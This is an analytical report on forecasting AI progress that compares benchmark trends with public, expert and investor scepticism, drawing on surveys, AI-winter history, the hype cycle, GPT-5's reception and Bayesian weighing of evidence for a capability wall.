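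Anthropic's gains also look smaller in productivity than in code output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR later estimated a doubling of pace from the company's models.

### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. AI tools from early 2025 can slow experts down, while tools from a year later speed them up. AI can multiply the amount of code while adding much less to the number of finished products. An agent can have a time horizon of many hours on METR's tests and 16 minutes at work, if the second figure is based on a higher success rate and on how long the tasks take an insider.

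The evidence about acceleration is harder to reconcile. On OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI finds for the whole frontier since late 2024. Yet OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. In one of its surveys, 27 of 28 respondents preferred its newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. If agents roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should have had a larger effect at OpenAI. The two indices use different tests and starting dates, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which would help to explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that AI speeds up research, but much less confident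 that it has doubled the pace across the industry.

OpenAI's "research intern" also looks less impressive against the company's own data. An agent on the October curve calculated above would complete a task of three eight-hour days about 17 percent of the time. The system can therefore be said to do such tasks, but few managers would rely on an intern who finished only about one in six.

The remaining dispute is whether reliability in real work is improving as slowly as Naam's figures suggest. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same sample of its March tasks and asking the researchers who set them to judge the results. If the success rate stayed below 80 percent on short tasks while it kept rising on long ones, that would be evidence of a plateau in reliability that most published tests would not detect.

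## How public doubt rises and falls with promises

If AI's reliability at work improves more slowly than its test scores, ordinary users might notice before researchers do, and opinion surveys could contain information that benchmarks miss. But most surveys don't include questions about what AI can do. "Scepticism about AI" in a headline can mean any of four doubts, and a person can hold one without the others.

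### Four doubts and the questions that measure them

Capability doubt is doubt that AI can do a given task now or will be able to soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* measures it with forecasts of when AI will complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours. People who accept that AI works may still doubt that it is useful to them, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) addresses this doubt with a question about productivity. People who find AI useful may still doubt its benefit, expecting it to do more harm than good. Gallup and Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both cover this doubt. Doubt about price is the belief that AI companies are worth less than investors pay for them, or spend more than they will earn back. Bank of America asks fund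 managers about it, and Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports their answers for November 2026.

| Question | Answers | Doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time? (spring 2026) | Median year: superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 | Capability | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Do chatbots help your productivity? (US, February 2026) | Help 30%, hurt 5%, neither 14%; 51% do not use them | Usefulness | Pew Research Center |
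| Will AI reduce the time you need to get things done? (30 countries, 2025) | Yes 56% | Usefulness | Stanford HAI |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? (2024) | Yes: experts 56%, public 17% | Benefit | Pew Research Center |
| Does AI do more harm than good? (US adults under 30, 2026) | More harm 47% | Benefit | Gallup |
| Are companies investing too much in AI? (fund managers, November 2026) | Net 38% yes | Price | Mint |

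People who use chatbots have fairly little doubt about their usefulness. Only 49 percent of the adults in Pew's sample used them, and 30 percent of the sample reported a gain in productivity, so about three in five users reported a gain.

The 56 and 17 percent that journalists often quote from Pew don't measure how capable people think AI is. Neither do the 73 and 23 percent mentioned at the start, which come from a question about AI's effect on how people do their jobs. In the same survey, 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts, who had papers or talks at AI conferences. Truck driving was an exception, with 62 percent of experts and 33 percent of the public expecting fewer jobs. For that occupation, the public does seem to doubt the technology, or at least to expect it later.

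By June 2026 the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs had risen to 71 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). People who fear AI often also think it is very capable. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 73 percent saw a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, about as many as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, and people who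 thought it had hit a wall would have little reason to want it slowed down.

A Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 comes closer to measuring what people think of AI's capability. According to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), 51 percent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but only 21 percent trusted its information most or almost all of the time. Someone who gives both answers thinks AI is improving quickly but still makes too many mistakes. OpenAI found something similar when it counted its agents' successes and failures.

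News reports make it easy to treat all these doubts as one. Infobae's article on the AI100 report, for example, presents the gap Pew found between experts and the public alongside the panel's findings about money and scaling.

### What people expect AI to be able to do

The best source on doubt about AI capabilities is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. It includes experts (AI researchers, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Judging by median predictions in the first results, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts and more in 21 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. Superforecasters agreed with the experts much more often, in 69 percent of forecasts, and usually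 expected less progress where they differed.

So the public does doubt AI's capability more than experts do. But many of these forecasts concern how widely people will use AI, which depends on usefulness, cost and law as well. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, for example, and the public expected 10 percent. (A list of highlights in Stanford HAI's yearly report gives the experts' figure as 80 percent, but its own text has 18.)

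Six percent of the public and 23 percent of experts predicted that AI would saturate the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, so both groups were too cautious, the public more so. But the public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of helping to solve one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The proofs announced in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the public was closer to the truth, though the institute has not yet accepted any of them.

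The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that the public doubts AI progress after 2026 more than progress during it. In April and May 2026, all three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of the year. They expected AI to complete tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours with 80 percent success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The groups disagreed about later years. The public's medians rise from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037, which implies a doubling about every seven years. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling in a little over a year, and METR's chart has recently shown one about every four months. The public's medians therefore describe progress that continues for some months and then almost stops, though few individuals may hold exactly this combination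 of views, because the medians come from separate questions.

The panel's "public" may also be unusual. It consists largely of engaged participants from earlier studies, whose answers the institute weights to resemble the American population. Of this group, 42 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 percent in Pew's survey. Different answer options and dates may explain part of the gap, but the panel probably likes AI more than Americans in general do. If people who like AI also expect more of it, Americans in general doubt AI's capabilities more than these forecasts suggest.

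### What the AI winters were about

The belief that doubt follows optimism comes largely from AI's history. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, governments and companies cut spending on AI after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. People call these periods AI winters. Machine translation had collapsed a little earlier.

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might translate texts in important fields within three to five years. American government agencies later asked a committee of scientists, ALPAC, to review the research they were funding. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, found machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as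 human translation, with no immediate or predictable prospect of a useful system. It also found no shortage of human translators. The committee recommended basic research on language, as well as tools to help translators, but American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for a decade or more.

ALPAC complained mainly about usefulness and cost, and it was right about the systems of its day. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a deeper technical criticism in 1960, using the sentence "The box was in the pen." A correct translation depends on knowing that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires such knowledge of the world and that the programs of 1960 had none. He also claimed that no imaginable program could supply it, which would have been a permanent wall for machine translation. He was wrong about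 that, since language models now routinely translate sentences of this kind.

James Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), the report that brought on the British winter, was mainly about capability. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote the report for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His technical explanation was combinatorial explosion. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five for each side, means examining 35¹⁰ sequences, or almost 3 million billion. Programs that searched every possibility could solve small puzzles but not real problems.

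John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were looking for ways to search less. Both men had a point. Exhaustive search never became practical, but researchers found ways for programs to discard most moves early, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. After Lighthill's report, Britain ended most of its support for AI outside a few universities. American funding also shrank, partly for a reason unrelated to AI's results. Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military use.

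The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But XCON also showed why the approach was hard to extend. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers had to change about half of them every year. Expert systems could also produce absurd answers, with no sign of uncertainty, when the rules did not cover a case. Critics who pointed out these problems were right, and their arguments still apply to any system whose knowledge people have to enter by hand.

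Funding also fell for other reasons. Many companies ran expert systems on special computers for Lisp, the field's main programming language. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then run the same programs for much less. Investors who lost money on Lisp machines therefore learned very little about the limits of AI. Around the same time, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA cut its AI spending under a new head of computing who regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming.

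These episodes fit the pattern of promise, disappointment and doubt. They also show why the phrase "every slowdown has been temporary" can mislead a forecaster. Critics were usually right about the methods in use, and although they were wrong whenever they declared the goal out of reach, it took decades to prove them wrong. For example, the computer chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted arrived 29 years late.

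### Thirty years of newspaper articles

Stories about AI winters tend to come from people inside the field. To find out what a general audience was reading, Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated each paragraph for relevance and optimism, and noted which hopes and worries from a list it contained.

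The results show that when the promises failed, newspapers mostly stopped writing about AI rather than switching to gloomy articles about it. The share of articles that mentioned AI fell from the start of the AI winter in 1987 to its lowest level in 1995, then rose sharply from 2009. Worry that the field was making too little progress was most common in 1988, as the expert systems boom ended. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

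After 2009, fear of losing control of AI became more than three times as common as in the 1980s, and fear for jobs also grew. Worry about slow progress became rarer, apart from a small late rise. Some of the later articles that readers marked as expressing this worry were about earlier disappointments. As AI improved, the press moved from doubting its capability to doubting its benefit, and the polls of 2026 suggest that much of the public did too.

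The evidence comes from one newspaper and includes the start of only one AI winter, so it can't establish a cycle. The readers agreed only 70 percent of the time about whether a text was optimistic. Fast and Horvitz also counted a worry as present if just one of the three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on military topics, it caught every true case, but about one in five of the labels it produced was false.

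### Gartner's curve

The consulting firm Gartner charted this pattern in 1995 as the "hype cycle". After a new technology attracts attention, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise slowly to a "plateau of productivity" as people learn what the technology is good for. The chart shows expectations, not what the technology can do, so a fall into the trough can happen whether technical progress is fast, slow or absent. In 2025, Gartner's analysts put generative AI on the way into the trough.

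The curve describes some technologies reasonably well, and the dot-com boom roughly followed it, but it does badly as a general law. In August 2024 *The Economist* traced technologies through Gartner's charts and found that perhaps a fifth went through the full sequence of excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many came into wide use without a slump, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. Michael Mullany, an investor, examined the charts from 2000 to 2016 and counted more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared in only one year.

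Optimists therefore can't cite the curve as a reason to expect AI to recover from a slump, because most technologies in the trough did not recover, and sceptics can't infer from high expectations that a slump is due. Gartner also places each technology on the curve by judgement, so its analysts may put one in the trough because commentators have become gloomy, and commentators may then cite the chart as confirmation.

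### GPT-5, from promise to disappointment

The recent episode closest to the pattern began with expectations for GPT-5. In early 2025 Sam Altman said, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5" (EDUCAUSE Review, *An AI Plateau?*, 2025). Elon Musk, among others, had gone further. In December 2024 he called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025, according to a list of such predictions compiled by the Forecasting Research Institute. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking with an expert who had a doctorate in any subject the user chose.

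Many users were disappointed within hours. Some charts in OpenAI's presentation had bars of the wrong height. The software that was supposed to send hard questions to a reasoning model and easy ones to a faster model failed for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. People who preferred the friendlier style of GPT-4o protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Landymore sums up the reception in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* as marginal gains on benchmarks and a model that many fans found worse to talk to. Critics had already said in 2022 and again in late 2024 that AI had hit a wall, so this explanation for the disappointment was familiar.

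OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as far more than a normal release, but it turned out to be a normal release on a steep trend. METR first estimated its 50 percent time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 less than four months earlier. That is a doubling time of roughly six months, slightly faster than the seven months METR had found for the whole period since 2019. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 beat the previous record by a small margin.

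The doubt then spread from capability to price. When a reporter asked Altman in mid-August whether investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, he said yes and compared the mood with the dot-com boom, according to Quartz's *AI stock boom is a bubble, fund managers say in BofA survey*. He also said that the models had "already saturated the chat use case". EDUCAUSE Review treats this as an admission that language models may be nearing their limits, but Altman was talking only about chat.

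### What failed in 95 percent of cases

A few days after Altman's remarks, news reports spread the claim that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing. The claim came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

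The number applies to AI tools that companies built or bought for a specific task. According to the report, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into regular use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 percent therefore include all the organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 5 out of 20 succeeded, a failure rate of 75 percent. The report's summary helped cause the confusion by applying the 5 percent to pilots as well.

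General chatbots did much better. Nearly 40 percent of organisations had deployed one, and employees at over 90 percent of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, often without permission. Much of the benefit from this use would never have appeared as a return on an official project. The researchers also looked for results only about six months after a pilot. Their project develops technology for the kind of agents the report recommends, so it had an interest in showing that existing tools fell short.

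*The GenAI Divide* is therefore some evidence that companies found it hard to fit AI into their work in early 2025. This raises a serious doubt for investors about AI's usefulness to firms. But the paper provides very little evidence about what the models could do, and none about whether they were still improving. Commentators nevertheless cited the 95 percent figure alongside GPT-5's reception and Altman's remark about investors as if all three showed that AI progress had hit a wall. American technology shares fell for several days that month. By October, 54 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey called technology stocks overvalued, up from about half in September, as Quartz reports.

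### How confidence returned

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the talk of a wall became quieter. Landymore writes that the release restored some faith in the industry, and that commentators' doubts shifted to OpenAI's ability to lead it. If the summer's doubt had rested on an argument about language models in general, another model of much the same kind should not have reduced it so easily, unless its results refuted that argument. Gemini 3 mainly refuted the idea that GPT-5 was as good as such models could get.

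Measured progress was somewhat faster that autumn than before GPT-5, but the mood changed more. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose by a factor of 1.5 from o3 to GPT-5 and, over an almost equally long interval, by 2.1 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out six days after Gemini 3. On METR's revised tasks, the second increase was also about 1.5, and the error ranges are wide enough that the two increases could have been the same size.

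Even after the recovery, headlines favoured the view that AI would hit a wall. Landymore's article quotes Yoshua Bengio on the "clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and its title presents this as experts' concern. Further down, Bengio calls a stall unlikely. He was describing a risk to investors who had bet on steady progress, and a person can take such a risk seriously even if its probability is only 10 or 20 percent.

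### Optimism and doubt together in 2026

Earlier doubt had followed fading optimism, but in 2026 the two appeared together. *Why fund managers are 'uber-bullish' despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) reports that fund managers in February were more optimistic than at any time since June 2021. In the same survey, a record number said that companies were investing too much, and managers named an AI bubble as the main risk to markets more often than any other. By June, according to Dagens PS's *56 procent av fondförvaltarna ser ingen AI-bubbla*, 43 percent thought AI stocks were in a bubble and 45 percent did not. The headline gives 56 percent as the share who see no bubble, but that is the share who placed AI investment in a "boom" phase, in answer to a different question.

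Worry about price then grew quickly. Mint's *Investors ditch semiconductor bets as AI bubble fears rise* reports that in August, 32 percent called an AI bubble the biggest risk to markets, and nearly two thirds wanted clearer evidence of income from AI before buying more AI shares. In November the net share who thought companies were overinvesting, meaning the percentage on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other, reached 38 percent, another record. The net share who held more technology stock than usual fell from 37 to 12 percent in one month, the steepest drop since 2006.

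AI capability rose that year, as the records on METR's time horizon, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath show, while fund managers grew more pessimistic. The November survey began on the 6th, one day after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic. Fund managers may still have been right to sell, since prices can be too high even while the product improves, but their mood was a misleading measure of AI progress that year.

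Public opinion about AI's benefits did not track fund managers' views or model releases. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in August 2024, and was 52 percent in June 2026. The disappointment over GPT-5 and the recovery after Gemini 3 had no visible effect on it. By contrast, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes on Gallup's question about harm improved for two years before the share who see more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 percent in 2026. That rise came in a year of rapid progress, and nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so failed promises seem an unlikely explanation for it.

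### Why the mood and the measurements differ

GPT-5's gains were ordinary by METR's measure, and the disappointment makes sense only in light of what Altman and others had led people to expect. People who had committed themselves to lower forecasts than the company leaders were, on the whole, more impressed by spring 2026, which supports this explanation. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, and it asked again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The explanation does not extend to the public as a whole, because 51 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they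 had expected.

Altman's remark about chat suggests another mechanism, that models already handle many people's everyday requests so well that a better model makes little difference. Pew's data make this plausible, since searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, and a quarter of adults or fewer use them for each of the more specialised purposes Pew listed, apart from work. But testing the claim would require people to compare an old model with a new one on their own tasks without knowing which was which, and none of these surveys did that. Altman also had an obvious interest in blaming a poor reception on easy tasks.

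There is better evidence that many people judge AI by weaker models than the ones researchers test. Shortly after GPT-5 launched, Altman said that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day, and that the launch had raised this to 7 percent. Among subscribers to the standard paid plan, the share rose from 7 to 24 percent. So until August 2025, almost all free users had formed their opinion of AI without the technique behind most of the previous year's progress. In February 2026, half of American adults used no chatbot. There is no proof, however, that better access reduces doubt. It evidently doesn't reduce doubt about AI's benefits, because adults under 30 use AI more than older people and have become more negative about its effects. To test whether it reduces doubt about AI's capabilities, someone would have to give a random group of people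 the best available model for some months and compare their forecasts with those of a group without it.

Language models have uneven abilities, and people can misjudge them as a result. A chart in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows models above the human level on several tests in 2025, while the best agent completed 66.3 percent of a set of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 72.35 percent for people. A person who watches an agent fail to fill in a form may conclude that it can't do anything harder. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan tested this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a model had answered one question, asked whether it would get another right, and collected nearly 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised as they would about a human being, who can usually solve an easier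 problem after solving a hard one, but this often didn't hold for the models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made them trust it too widely. The same habit can therefore make people doubt a model too much after a silly mistake and trust it too much after an impressive answer.

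## How much public doubt should change a forecast

Many people doubt AI progress because of weak models, silly mistakes or broken promises, but some of them may also have noticed a real limit. A forecaster can weigh this doubt using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such doubt if a wall exists divided by the probability of seeing it if none does. If people would be equally doubtful either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster learns nothing from the doubt, however widespread it is.

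Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 15 percent probability to the claim, defined earlier, that present methods have a wall at 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Then many newspapers run headlines saying that AI progress is over. The forecaster thinks these headlines had a 90 percent chance of appearing if the wall exists and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't, because journalists write about disappointing products in any year. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, so the probability of a wall rises only to about 21 percent.

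Suppose instead that a developer announces that its next training run, ten times as expensive as its last, will add at least 10 points, and the new model gains only 2. That shortfall might have a 60 percent chance of happening if the wall exists and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The ratio of 6 raises the same 15 percent probability of a wall to about 51 percent.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance if the wall exists | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 15% |
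|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical headlines appear | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 21% |
| No sceptical headlines appear | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 4% |
| The head of an AI company denies that there is a wall | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 13% |
| A specific prediction of progress fails | 60% | 10% | 6 | 51% |

A year without sceptical headlines would be stronger evidence against a wall than a year full of them would be for one, because their absence would be surprising if a wall existed.

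The 60 percent figure has some basis in history. Talk of a wall spread in 2022, in late 2024 and after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and each time the best score kept rising. The 90 percent figure is closer to a guess, since nobody has yet seen language models as a whole hit a wall.

The same ratio changes the earlier forecast for 2027 very little. If sceptical headlines are 1.5 times as likely before a slow year as before any other, seeing them raises the probability of a slowdown from 20 to 27 percent. The median time horizon stays at about 310 hours, and the average falls by about 8 percent.

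### What Marcus claimed in 2022

The best-known claim of a wall comes from Gary Marcus's Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun mocked it. LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls, as Marcus recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). Marcus is more cautious in the essay's text than in its title, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and are "perhaps" nearing a point of diminishing returns.

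In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, from March 2024, Marcus reviewed about twenty of the essay's statements and judged most still true and the rest open or pending. In early 2025, he claimed in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the essay had been vindicated.

| Claim in the essay | Marcus's later verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may already be near its scaling limits | One more huge advance came, then pure scaling disappointed (2025) | Wrong about the next step, since GPT-4 was a large improvement; better supported for pretraining after GPT-4 |
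| Scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever | Still true (2024) | Correct, but no outcome could have contradicted it |
| Machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language | Still true (2024) | Too vague to score without a test of "genuinely" |
| Deep learning is a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs | Open (2024) | Too vague to score, because "tiny" and "trustworthy" have no measure |
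| Scaling might not lead to safe autonomous driving | Pending or still true, with no commercial rollout (2024) | No car drives itself everywhere, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| Deep learning often makes stupid errors | Still true (2024) | Correct, though newer models no longer make many of the errors the essay describes |

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay appeared. Marcus says he had been agnostic about how many more leaps would come. That is a fair reading of his words, but it means the essay didn't help anyone predict how good models would be in 2023 or 2025.

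His main claim also became firmer as he later described the essay. In 2024 he said the essay implied that scaling "might not" solve the problems he had listed. By 2025 he called it a "key claim" that merely adding data and computation to existing language models "would not" lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The later version is a real prediction, and nothing has refuted it. But nobody is likely to test it, because developers now combine pretraining with other methods.

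Marcus deserves more credit for saying that developers would need additional techniques, an unpopular view at the time. Two months after his essay, Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that "the Game is Over" and that everything was now about scale. If he meant mainly larger pretraining runs, he was wrong, because much of the progress soon came from reasoning models. But his post also called for safer and more efficient models, so he too could claim to have been right.

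The essay's specific examples are more useful to a forecaster than its general claims. Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who mixed a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." If mistakes like this came from a permanent flaw, larger and better-trained models should have kept making them. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts his 2022 prediction that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would overcome such failures. Pinker, a psychologist, guessed that the failures would persist, but GPT-4 easily solved the example they had debated, a simple sum about trophies on a table. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

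Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that this will happen at today's level or just below human ability. He is right that a sceptic needs a reason to expect the limit at a particular point. But someone who has no idea where the limit is must give some probability to reaching it next year.

### Orion and the reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved far less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, according to OpenAI employees who had used or tested it. They said Orion was better at language but perhaps not at programming, and that it might cost more to run. OpenAI was considering releasing it without a GPT name. According to Obsolete, Altman had told staff in May that he expected a significantly better model.

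Reuters then quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another AI company. He said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Altman responded to the talk of a wall by posting "there is no wall" on X.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, so the doubt about the name was unfounded. The rest of the report was fairly accurate. The model was expensive and only moderately better than GPT-4o. It beat GPT-4o at repairing software but did worse than a smaller reasoning model. Sutskever was right that larger pretraining was no longer the best way to make progress, but "plateaued" was too strong, since bigger runs still improved models.

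Altman was right that there was no wall, judging by the best available score. The month after his post, o1 beat the record on Epoch AI's index by a wide margin, and GPT-5 scored higher still the following August. But he gave no method, measure or date, so his post is too vague to score as a forecast. Altman also knew about models that the public could not yet test. His denial would have been better evidence if he had said what the next model would be able to do.

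At the time, Obsolete would not bet against further improvement but expected it to be slower than in the previous twelve years. Models did keep improving, but the expected slowdown probably did not happen. On Epoch AI's index, models have gained points faster since the autumn of 2024 than in the years just before it, though the index does not cover the full twelve years.

### Forecasts with dates

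In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. According to Marcus, no radiologist had lost their job to it by 2022, and he repeated this in 2024. Software matched specialists on some narrow tests of reading scans, but radiologists also have to recognise faulty images and consider the patient's history. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he was right about the direction, a medical school that had taken his advice would have trained too few radiologists for years.

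Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025 was vague, but wrong on most readings. The best models at that time still failed about half of METR's software tasks that take people about five hours, and they made mistakes that no competent adult would make.

The sceptics' clearest miss was in mathematics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Williams. It did so in July 2025. A more optimistic forecaster who had said 30 percent would have given that result 13 times the probability. Even when forecasters are well calibrated, events they give a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen, and Williams presumably chose this example because it is so striking. But forecasters also underestimated progress on the FrontierMath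 problems.

Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. It found that the measured quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event forecast for two years ahead would take about three. Kokotajlo's group graded its own work, as Marcus did, but *AI 2027* contained dates and numbers that other people can check.

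Williams thinks the record on capabilities favours the enthusiasts over many of their critics. These cases support him on tests and well-defined tasks. The enthusiasts did worse when they predicted that AI would take over a whole occupation or surpass people in general. But this is a small collection of famous forecasts, and people tend to remember their opponents' worst ones.

Some financial forecasts can't be scored either. In February 2025 Marcus told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". The Nasdaq share index fell by more than a fifth that spring, but mainly because of American tariffs, and set new records by the summer. Because Marcus gave no date, size or cause, both he and his critics can say they were right.

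### What the 76 percent were asked

Expert doubt could have a higher likelihood ratio than headlines, because researchers know more about how the models work. The most quoted evidence is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, conducted for its March 2025 report. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI, 76 percent of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

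The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 percent were students, 67 percent worked mainly at universities and 19 percent in company research. Just over half were from North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so the 76 percent may be based on fewer than 475 people. For example, about 260 answered the questions on reasoning, and fewer than 150 answered those on robots and other physical systems. AAAI warns of bias in this last group because its members chose the topic.

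Someone could choose "very unlikely" and still expect rapid progress. The question was about reaching AGI, a much higher bar than further improvement, and it set no date. It also covered only scaling up current approaches, so a researcher who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2030 should have given the same answer as one who thought it would take a century. According to the report's chapter on robots, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents that perform as well as people or better.

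Of the respondents who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. People with this view would probably doubt that scaling alone could produce AGI whether or not language models were about to stall. The survey is therefore very weak evidence for a wall at 180 on the ECI, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is better evidence that AGI will need new ideas.

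Journalists made the survey question more dramatic. Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, suggests that current models lead nowhere, but the survey did not ask about that. Live Science also says the question was about large language models, when it was about all current approaches. This change matters less, because anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches would be enough must also doubt that scaling language models alone would be.

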